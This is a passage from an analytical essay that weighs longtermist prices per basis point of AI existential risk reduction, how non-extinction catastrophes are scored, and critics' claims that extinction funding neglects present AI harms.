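Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assume a 0.1% risk, which implies a price of $10 billion per basis point. If there will be a hundred trillion future people, AI safety at that price is still far better than bednets, because the two break even at $40 trillion per basis point. Yet Zhang would hesitate to pay even $1 billion, and $10 billion is above Sempere's ceiling. A longtermist can therefore rank AI safety far above global health and still find no particular grant good enough to fund.

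The uncertainty about prices has little effect on the ranking for donors who accept such a large future and are confident that the work lowers the risk. It matters much more to donors who count only people alive now. Their break-even price of $3 billion to $4 billion falls inside the range of market prices, so whether AI safety beats bednets depends on which price estimate they believe.

### Whether anyone funds by these numbers

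Zhang proposed a *.01% Fund* (2022), pronounced "Basis Fund", that would invite projects that could lower existential risk by at least one basis point if everything went well, at a cost of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. The fund would make seed grants of $30,000 to $10 million, and larger funders would take over the projects that did well. Zhang hoped that a clear target would make applicants more ambitious and that grantmakers would get better at judging quantitative claims with practice. He complained that the grants and research questions he saw at Rethink Priorities never included estimates of how much risk they would remove if they went extremely well.

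The fund would mostly have stayed out of AI safety, the cause that gets the most money. Zhang, the strongest advocate of a price per basis point, thought it would help least there, since it was hard to estimate the effect of work on AI, or even to say confidently whether that work was raising or lowering the risk. He had in mind engineering projects against a specific danger, such as vaccine platforms, sequencing to detect new pathogens, or refuges where people could survive a catastrophe.

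Zhang expected the optimizer's curse to inflate the estimates, so that the fund might support projects that together claimed to save ten Earths. He didn't think this was fatal, because later funders could be more sceptical before spending hundreds of millions. Verbal arguments for grants also suffer from the same bias, without anyone noticing. A commenter said that when ALLFED, a non-profit that studies how to feed people after a global disaster, estimated its own cost-effectiveness, some funders liked it less because they found the figures exaggerated. By September 2022, Zhang had no real plans to start the fund.

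Sempere writes that grantmakers usually rely on expert intuition and an implicit bar, and that the Long-Term Future Fund spent around an hour on each grant, which leaves little time for modelling extinction risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses numbers, but only to compare applicants with one another, so its evaluators don't need to set a price for a basis point. No large AI safety funder seems to have published a newer price than Cotra's, even though far more money has become available since 2021.

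A price would at least make funders' expectations easier to examine. At Sempere's target price, the $1 billion or so that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026 would lower existential risk by almost 200 basis points. At $100 million per basis point, it would lower the risk by 10 basis points, and at Cotra's cautious price, by a twentieth of a basis point. Grantmakers who believe the first figure should be able to explain how this year's grants could lower the risk that much.

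Some evidence could narrow the range. Sempere suggests comparing people who only just got into a research fellowship with those who only just missed out. If both groups were equally likely to be doing useful safety work five years later, the fellowship would be achieving very little. The comparison would need several rounds of applicants, because each round has few borderline cases. He also recommends having forecasters make their estimates separately, read one another's reasons and then revise, which would reduce the copying that worried Zhang.

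A fellowship study might show that $10 million produced five additional researchers instead of twenty. That fourfold difference would matter a great deal to anyone choosing between fellowships, but the superforecasters' and the summit's estimates of the risk itself differ by a factor of 66. Participants in the forecasting tournament debated one another before giving their final answers, and superforecasters and domain experts disagreed more about AI than about any other danger.

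## How catastrophes short of extinction are scored

Longtermists judge a disaster that humanity survives mainly by the chance that it leaves the future permanently worse. Its long-run weight is the probability of a permanent loss multiplied by the size of that loss.

Suppose a war kills 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, and has a 1% chance of permanently ending civilisation's prospects. It is scored as a hundredth as bad as an existential catastrophe. If there would otherwise be a hundred trillion future people, the 1% chance is an expected loss of a trillion lives, more than a thousand times the war's death toll. The table shows how the score changes with the chance of permanent loss.

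| Chance that the war causes permanent loss | Score, as a share of an existential catastrophe | Expected future lives lost | Basis points gained by making the war one percentage point less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | One thousandth | 100 billion | 0.1 |
| 1% | One hundredth | 1 trillion | 1 |
| 10% | One tenth | 10 trillion | 10 |

Two donors who agree on the death toll could therefore differ by a factor of a hundred in how much they would pay to prevent the war.

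Even a tiny chance of permanent loss can change a ranking. The hypothetical $10 million grant against an engineered virus ranked below the AI safety grant once future people were counted, because the example assumed that civilisation would certainly recover. If the virus had just a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending humanity's prospects, the virus grant would rank higher. The example generously assumed that this grant made the pandemic a full percentage point less likely, but longtermists can still ignore a disaster only if recovery is almost certain.

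### Would the survivors recover?

*Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse* notes that people who expect civilisation to recover tend to favour work on extinction or dystopia, while others make preventing collapse a top priority. Few people have studied whether civilisation would recover. Luisa Rodriguez may have spent more time on the question than anyone else, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*.

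In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Rodriguez asks only whether a collapse would kill everyone within about a generation. She considers this exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity dies and the infrastructure survives, and very unlikely if 90% die and a nuclear winter follows. She still considers it fairly unlikely if 99.99% die, leaving 800,000 people. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

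Rodriguez expects leftover food and supplies to last a reduced population between a year and a decade, long enough for people to learn to farm and fish. One to two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and 100 to 1,000 survivors might be enough to repopulate the Earth. Survivors would live in scattered groups, so a drought or an epidemic that destroyed one group would leave others intact. She illustrates this with an example of 8 million survivors in which each group has a 99% chance of dying out, independently of the rest.

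| How the 8 million survivors live | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|
| 800 groups of 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 groups of 100,000 | 45% |
| 8 groups of 1 million | 92% |

Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group as large as those in the last two figures would have a 99% chance of dying out. But she warns that the calculation understates the danger if the groups' fates are linked, as they might be when a nuclear winter ruins harvests across a hemisphere. Her research was also quick, with two or three hours spent on whether people could farm through such a winter.

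In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that humanity would probably rebuild an advanced civilisation even after losing 99% of its members, though it might take centuries. He worries, among other things, that earlier generations will have burned the coal that survivors would need to industrialise again. In a passage quoted in Schliesser's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), he writes that seven to ten degrees of warming would do enormous harm to poor tropical countries and be a "colossal injustice", but that he finds it hard to see how it could lead directly to civilisational collapse.

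In a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video about MacAskill's chapter, Haydn Belfield reports that his own research also found unrecoverable collapse unlikely. A commenter on Rodriguez's essay is less optimistic, because the first industrialisation used up cheap fossil fuels and the easily mined phosphorus needed for fertiliser.

Ord's estimates imply a low score for most large disasters. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020) reports that he puts the chance of nuclear war ending humanity this century at about one in a thousand. Disasters that kill billions without ending humanity's prospects are probably much more likely. If a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity had, say, a 5% chance of happening and accounted for all of Ord's one in a thousand, such a war would have a 2% chance of causing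 permanent loss if it happened. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* notes that Ord intends his figures only to show the right order of magnitude.

A war that kills a tenth of humanity is far milder than any of Rodriguez's cases, so it would have almost no chance of starving everyone. Nearly all of the 1% in the first example would have to come from something other than starvation. Frightened people might accept a dictatorship they could never remove, or governments might build powerful AI in a hurry. A commenter on *Irrecoverable collapse* raises the similar possibilities of a later global totalitarian regime and worse values in AI systems. The chances of such outcomes are much harder to estimate than food stocks.

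A collapse could lower civilisation's chance of a long future even if recovery were certain. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* measures the chance of eventually settling other stars, allowing for several collapses along the way. Suppose the present period of danger carries a total existential risk of 20%, and humanity is halfway through it, with about 11% risk remaining. If a collapse sends civilisation back to the start of the period and it is certain to recover, its chance of a long future drops from 89% to 80%. The collapse therefore scores about a tenth as bad as an existential catastrophe. The score would be lower if the survivors learned enough from the first attempt to make the second one safer.

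### Present harms as risk factors

A risk factor is Ord's term for a situation that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes humanity less able to respond to one, even if it isn't one itself. The usual example is war between great powers, which might lead them to use biological weapons. A factor's score is total existential risk with the factor minus total existential risk without it. If total risk is 17% in a century of hostility and would be 16% in a century of peace, hostility has a score of 100 basis points.

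*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies this idea to AI systems already in use or close to release. Social media companies' AI systems promote posts that make people angry, including false ones. In a severe pandemic, people who believed the false posts might refuse vaccines or ignore a quarantine. Polarised parliaments might fail to pass laws to reduce existential risks. Rivalry over AI could make nuclear war more likely and tempt developers to cut corners on safety, while AI surveillance could help a government make its rule permanent.

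Under these arguments, longtermists would give higher priority to war, the loss of shared facts and the kind of power concentration that surveillance makes possible. Mass unemployment is not among the paper's main pathways, though it could plausibly add to polarisation. Wrongful arrests, biased hiring and stolen savings would gain priority only if they damaged trust in institutions badly enough to affect how a country handled a catastrophe, which most cases wouldn't do.

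In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram of the pathways, rivalry between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk they consider, while surveillance affects only one, the risk of a stable repressive regime. They tentatively conclude that rivalry deserves more research. But the number of pathways is a poor guide to research priorities, because one strong pathway can carry more risk than five weak ones. The surveillance pathway also leads to permanent disempowerment without another disaster in between.

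The diagram contains no probabilities. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call comparisons based on it speculative and say that adding numbers would be challenging. At least one pathway, AI's contribution to climate change, looks negligible on rough numbers. The paper cites an estimate that the technology industry produced 3% to 3.6% of global greenhouse gas emissions in 2020. If existential risk from climate change is one in a thousand, as Ord estimates, and falls in proportion to emissions, eliminating all the industry's emissions would reduce that risk by about a third of a basis point (0.003 percentage points). AI accounted for only part of those emissions.

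War has better estimates. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at 0.05% to 2%. Stephen Clare, quoted in *Can a war cause human extinction?*, estimates a 45% chance of direct conflict between great powers this century. Dividing the first estimate by the second suggests that such a conflict scores between a thousandth and a twenty-fifth of an existential catastrophe. Clare also gives about a 1% chance of a war that causes extinction, which the post quoting him disputes. All these numbers are judgments, and none isolates how much AI adds to the chance of war.

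### Many small harms and one collapse

Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University thinks that lesser harms could also combine to destroy civilisation. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risk, in which one abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system ends humanity's prospects, with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Ord's account of existential catastrophe leaves out accumulative risk because he has in mind a single decisive event, not a series of events that are "bad in sum".

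In her main scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Distrust hampers attempts to restore order, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

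If harms combine like this, the score of each one depends on the others. Suppose, in a toy example, that society can get through the blackout as long as at least one of five supports holds: trusted news, working markets, secure networks, fair courts or high employment. If all five have failed, the collapse is permanent. If each has an independent 50% chance of having failed, the chance that all have failed is about 3.1%. A jobs programme that cuts the chance that employment has failed to 25% would halve the risk of permanent collapse in a blackout, a reduction of about 156 basis points. If the other four supports each had only a 10% chance of having failed, the same programme would reduce the risk by a quarter of a basis point.

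This argument raises the priority of mass unemployment the most. Karnofsky gave it lower priority partly because it would develop gradually, but in Kasirzadeh's scenario, slowly accumulating harm is what makes society fragile. Surveillance, the concentration of wealth and the loss of shared facts also become higher priorities, and war matters more as one of the ways a crisis could spread. Kasirzadeh does not claim that every social harm has existential implications. Fraud might matter if it became so common that people stopped trusting banks, but a single fraud that wiped out one family's savings would still count for little.

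Her argument is weakest where it moves from collapse to permanent collapse. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. That is a reason to think a collapse could be worldwide, but much less reason to think it would be permanent. Rodriguez expects survivors to be more isolated from one another than people are now, so a failure in one place would no longer reach everyone.

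Kasirzadeh describes how an accumulative catastrophe could happen but does not estimate its probability. She leaves the critical thresholds to later research and suggests using computer simulations to refine the hypothesis. She also wants safety researchers to give as much attention to how social harms compound as to how a superintelligent system could fail. Her argument is a good reason to study these harms, but it doesn't justify equal attention without some idea of how likely each route to catastrophe is.

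### Futures that differ without a catastrophe

Bostrom's maxipok rule treats all futures without an existential catastrophe alike. MacAskill and Assadi argue against it in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. They accept longtermism for the sake of the argument but think many actions could improve the far future without changing existential risk.

They divide an action's effect on the future into two parts:

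effect = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript 0 means without the action, and 1 means with it. The first part is the action's existential impact, and the second is its trajectory impact.

In one example, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would be more authoritarian and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% worse for as long as it lasts. If the future without this government would be worth 100 points, the government's existential impact is +1 and its trajectory impact is −5. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the world government, even though it makes the expected future 4 points worse.

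The rule would still work well if nearly every future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, and if nothing people did could lead to a future in between. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to believe this:

- **Good civilisations might keep improving until they are nearly ideal.** Bostrom has suggested something like this. MacAskill and Assadi answer that an immortal dictator could learn what is morally best and not care, or take steps to avoid learning it.
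- **Value might have a ceiling that any decent civilisation would approach.** But there seems to be no matching limit on how bad things can get. A tiny chance of suffering on a cosmic scale could then make humanity's survival a bad thing in expectation, which is hardly a defence of maxipok.
- **The best use of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary uses.** Almost any other future would then be nearly worthless by comparison. They are undecided about this, but point out that different groups might divide up space. If the groups that used their resources best held 30% of them instead of 20%, the future would be about half as good again.

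Improvements also have to last. MacAskill and Assadi think that powerful AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, checking its goals against stored backups. Groups that settled other star systems might also keep them forever, since the distances would favour defenders. The two think values or institutions are at least as likely to become fixed this century as humanity is to go extinct. Even a short dictatorship could have permanent effects, because a ruler who seized power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and powerful AI might arrive during those years.

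If they are right, concentration of power would gain the most priority. It would matter even if the resulting regime were only somewhat worse than a democracy, a case that ordinary existential risk accounting leaves out. The legal rights of digital minds and the division of space would also gain priority, although neither is a present harm. Loss of shared facts would matter more if it led to worse decisions shortly before institutions became fixed, and war would matter more if it changed who made those decisions. MacAskill's 2025 essay series *Better Futures* includes preventing disasters short of extinction among the ways to make the future better. Unemployment would gain priority mainly if workers lost political power when employers no longer needed them. Fraud and wrongful arrests would stay near the bottom.

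The 1% and the 5% in the world government example are invented, and the claim that lock-in is as likely as extinction is a judgment. MacAskill and Assadi propose that longtermists work on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, roughly as much as ten basis points of existential risk. They do not calculate which events qualify or how much a grant could achieve, whereas AI safety grants have at least some price estimates, though poor ones.

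A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* objects that maxipok can't be false because Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb. This describes Bostrom's position fairly, but a donor who uses the rule still needs to know when following it leads to bad decisions.

### Is direct work still cheaper?

Someone could accept all three challenges and still fund work aimed directly at extinction because they think it removes more existential risk per dollar. This reasoning could apply to war, which 80,000 Hours regards as a top problem but less neglected than some others, since thousands of people in governments, think tanks and universities already work on it. 80,000 Hours also thinks that reducing the risk of great power war is very difficult.

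Zhang was willing to pay $100 million for each basis point of existential risk removed, so a peace programme with that budget would need to remove at least one basis point to compete. If war between great powers has a 45% chance of happening and adds 2 percentage points to total existential risk, the programme would have to make war about 0.2 percentage points less likely. If war adds only 0.05 percentage points, the programme would have to make it nine percentage points less likely, which is unrealistic to expect for $100 million.

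Indirect work can also fail at more points. A campaign against false information has to change what people believe, the change has to improve a government's response to some danger, and the better response has to avert a permanent loss. If each step has a 10% chance of success, the whole campaign has one chance in a thousand. But AI safety research also depends on several steps. It has to succeed, companies have to use it, and it has to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

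The claim that direct work is cheaper is therefore plausible but unproven. The cost of reducing risk by a basis point through AI safety work is very uncertain and probably rises as donors spend more. Reducing a risk factor may lower several existential risks at once, but so might success with AI, if safe AI systems helped prevent wars and pandemics. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* lists this among the unknowns in any full comparison, since benign AI might secure the future or might leave people able and willing to use powerful weapons against each other.

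The case for prioritizing direct work on existential risk is strongest when the alternative is spending on unemployment or ordinary diplomacy, where governments already spend far more than AI safety donors could. It is weakest for work on power concentration, because stopping a small group from using AI to seize permanent control is itself direct work on existential risk. Some work on war is almost as direct. 80,000 Hours sees particular promise in people who understand both international conflict and the risks from advanced AI, and says there are far too few of them.

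## The charge that extinction funding neglects people harmed now

Wrongful arrests and emptied bank accounts count for very little when longtermists compare catastrophes. Researchers who study such harms often object, usually for several reasons at once. They argue that talk of extinction may distract the public and lawmakers from what AI is doing now, and that the money and talent that go into preventing extinction might otherwise have gone into reducing present harms. They also think it unjust for speculative future people to outweigh marginalised people alive today, and illegitimate for a few donors to set priorities for everyone.

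Evidence could refute the complaints that extinction work takes attention and money from other causes. The complaints about injustice and legitimacy are moral, and they could be right even if extinction work had never taken either.

### Attention and regulation

In June 2023, a month after heads of AI companies signed the statement on extinction risk, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, 2023). The editorial also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion.

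Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR to counter big technology companies' influence on AI, made a similar charge that month. She called the extinction story a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. A committee of Britain's House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024).

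Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned these complaints into an argument with explicit premises. The opening premise lists four effects of talk about existential risk:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It leads companies to steer public discussion towards future risks.
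- It leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet.

The other premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is real, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from current harms.

They find most of these links unsupported. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Technology executives are prominent because they have money and power. Tobacco and energy executives had both in earlier debates, and they usually played risks down. Companies also react to present harms when their reputation suffers. In 2024 Google took an image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. That year California's governor, Gavin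 Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that attention is a fixed quantity. They point to Google searches for AI ethics, which held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about current harms might want developers to remove biased and abusive text from training data, which someone worried about an AI takeover might consider useless.

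Their analysis shows that critics have not proved the charge. It is weaker evidence that the charge is false, because a few laws and company decisions can't show what would have happened without the talk of extinction. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

Later events in California support them in part. In September 2025 Newsom signed a law that makes the largest developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he signed another that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Concern about catastrophe had produced a law, but the legislature evidently still had the capacity to deal with present harms.

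Where governments have turned away from present harms, they have mostly given reasons other than extinction risk. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses, because he thought it held back innovation. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. This is probably the clearest example of a safety body setting aside a present harm, but the stated reason was security, and the institute gained a new team to study crimes such as fraud and the production of child abuse images.

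### What extinction headlines do to people's worries

The effect of such messages on the public is easier to test. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced each sample for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

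One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

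The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the p-value, corrected for the large number of tests. It is roughly the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
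| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

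The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. They fell only in May, when people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. In June, participants in every group considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

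Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses, but they can't show what years of such coverage would do. People can also raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a donor can't spend the same dollar on two causes. A minister who reads about extinction might worry just as much as before about biased hiring software, and still use the only free slot in the parliamentary timetable for a bill on the most advanced models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically"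 come at the expense of present problems.

Extinction may not be a very effective message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern than those about extinction. The researchers work for organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation. The findings give such groups a reason to talk more about present harms, whatever they think of extinction.

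### Money and talent

Gebru has also described displacement from her own experience. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 Truthdig conversation with the philosopher Émile Torres, she said that people preoccupied with superintelligence used to be on the fringe of AI research, where she could avoid them. She said they had since moved to the forefront of the funding, and she felt they were "preventing me from doing my job". Her example was Anthropic, which she said had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism. Much of that money bought shares in the company, though, so it probably would not otherwise have gone to charity.

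Other funders do pay for work on present harms. The table lists some of their larger announcements.

| Funder | Announced | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation and Amazon | 2019 | Up to $20 million over three years | Research on fairness in AI |
| British government, through Responsible AI UK | 2023 | £31 million | University research on responsible AI |
| Ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur | November 2023 | Over $200 million | AI in the public interest, including the rights of workers and consumers |
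| Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations | October 2025 | $500 million over five years | Democracy, education, work, culture and security |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 2026 | $200 million | AI's effects on workers |

Humanity AI, led by the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, averages $100 million a year. Coefficient Giving committed three and a half times that amount to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, and expects to commit at least ten times that amount in 2026. The true gap between funding for catastrophic risks and funding for present harms could be larger, because some of Humanity AI's money will go to education and culture, where it may not address any harm. It could also be smaller, because some safety research helps against present harms too. Several Humanity AI members also took part in the 2023 pledge, so adding the two amounts could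 count some dollars twice.

Public spending makes the comparison harder still. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination, had a budget of about $455 million in 2024. Those laws apply whether a manager or a computer program rejects an applicant, but few of the commission's cases concerned AI. A more direct comparison is possible in Britain, where the government gave £31 million to Responsible AI UK and £100 million to a taskforce on the most advanced models in 2023.

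Whether one cause took money from the other depends on what the donors would have done otherwise, and a gap in spending does not show that. Given how Open Philanthropy divided its budget, Moskovitz and Tuna's AI money would most likely have gone to malaria nets and campaigns against cages for hens. Ford and MacArthur were never major funders of work on extinction. Displacement is more plausible within a single public budget such as Britain's, though even there nobody knows whether the £100 million would have gone to research on fairness, hospitals or tax cuts.

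No study appears to have isolated the effect of AI safety funding on spending to reduce present harms. Spending on both has grown, which rules out the simplest version of the charge, that extinction funding leaves less and less for everything else. But funding for present harms might have grown faster without it. A researcher could compare universities that narrowly won a large safety grant with those that narrowly missed one, and count how many of their students and staff were studying fairness or labour conditions five years later.

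Such a study might well find an effect on talent. A computer scientist who can test a language model for deception can also test it for racial bias, but a fellowship to work on deception leaves less time for bias. If half of the roughly 1,100 people in AI safety would otherwise have worked on present harms, that work has lost about 550 researchers. If most of them would have gone into advertising or finance, the loss is small. Safety money may also have brought in people who later turned to present harms.

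AI safety funding could also displace work on current harms inside companies. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who formerly led the White House's science office, pointed out in *Science* in July 2023 that AI companies were cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current products while apparently investing heavily in AI safety. They didn't show that the investment caused the cuts, and technology companies were cutting many kinds of jobs that year.

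### Whose suffering counts

Gebru and Torres trace the injustice to the history of the ideas behind advanced AI. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements share some members and often share hopes, such as settling space and using technology to surpass human biology. Torres, a former longtermist, calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and says that twentieth-century eugenicists developed it. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their conclusion that the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) inherited discriminatory attitudes from eugenics. They also conclude that this effort produces systems that harm marginalised groups, and that its leaders use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

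This history may help explain who joined the field and which futures its members find attractive, but it can't settle whether AI might kill everyone. A warning can be correct even if the people who first gave it had ugly beliefs. The bundle also groups people who want to build such AI quickly with people who want to stop them. The Future of Life Institute, which critics commonly count as longtermist, organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

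The philosopher Alice Crary criticises the moral theory itself in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). She argues that longtermists add up wellbeing from a detached "point of view of the universe", from which nobody can recognise an injustice. One has to know how police have treated black people in the past to see what is wrong when police repeatedly arrest innocent black men on the basis of face-recognition matches. A calculation that records only some weeks in jail leaves out that history. Some effective altruists answer that their methods could in principle assess social movements too. Crary thinks this answer fails because it keeps the detached method.

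She argues persuasively that a count of lives or wellbeing leaves out much of what people mean by injustice, but it is less clear that this discredits the count. A virus that kills half a city is a disaster however one understands its history, and someone deciding whether to fund vaccines needs to estimate how many people it could kill.

Crary also shows how concern for the far future can work against the poor. In his thesis, Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country could be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries tend to be more innovative and economically productive. Those qualities matter if the value of saving a life depends mostly on its effects over millions of years. Beckstead later added a note saying that he does not consider lives in rich countries intrinsically more valuable and that public health work should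 generally prioritize worse-off countries. The note qualifies his conclusion more than his reasoning, which still makes a person's importance depend partly on their influence.

Crary's most alarming claim is that the same arithmetic could justify mass killing. If there will be a hundred trillion future people, reducing extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) saves ten billion lives in expectation, so the arithmetic would favor sacrificing a million people to achieve it. Many longtermists reject such trades, and Crary acknowledges that some actively oppose them, but she thinks their theory offers too few safeguards. Her argument is not evidence that AI safety donors have funded anything like this, and the research grants and fellowships they do fund don't require such a sacrifice.

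In her latest statement of the case, the speech *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) complains that AI safety deals only with a hypothetical rogue system and leaves out privacy, bias, the exploitation of workers and energy use. She says longtermists treat building advanced AI as a philanthropic project that outweighs these harms. She also finds it unclear why today's language models should ever become able to act on their own. Her criticism is fair when applied to executives who defend their companies in this way, but it applies less well to donors who pay researchers to find faults in those companies' products.

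The main reply is that people alive today also want to survive. Price accuses *Nature* of neglecting a basic rule of risk management, which he calls "big bang, low bar": the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. The possible victims of extinction include eight billion living people, so his argument does not depend on future generations. As a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI, he suggests the safety record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI by 2100, at 0.38%, is 38,000 times that limit. Price isn't a neutral judge, because he used to direct a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk.

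Marginalised people share the interest in survival, so work against extinction serves them too, but that doesn't show how much they would want to spend on it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which looks at AI from the global South, says that the existential framing of wealthy countries means "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It mentions misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's language models. A Kenyan voter has an interest in preventing both extinction and the next such campaign, and may reasonably think that donors elsewhere divide their money wrongly between the two.

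Longtermists can also reply that the poor would suffer most in a catastrophe. At the end of 2021, a year after the first COVID-19 vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. An engineered pandemic or a collapse in world trade would probably hurt the same countries first. This is a good argument for preventing disasters in general, but a weak one for ranking extinction above the rest, because extinction would kill everyone, while wealth helps people survive recoverable disasters.

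Much of this disagreement may be about forecasts and causes rather than justice. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Values played a larger part in disputes about AI companionship. Guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of the critics discussed here, but the finding fits some of those critics' writing. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, for example, describes long-term risks as "imagined" and says that focusing on them does a disservice to people whom AI affects today. Someone who thinks the risks are imaginary could oppose spending on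 them whatever their view of justice.

People on both sides also see some overlap in the work. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time*, the AI researchers Brauner and Chan argue that addressing current problems could help prevent extinction. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by sceptics in *Noema*, likewise suggests that focusing on present concerns would counter longer-term dangers. For instance, a law that lets outside experts examine a company's models could help them find both racial bias and instructions for making a virus. The overlap has limits, because compensating a man for a wrongful arrest does not help control a superintelligent system.

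### Who gets to decide

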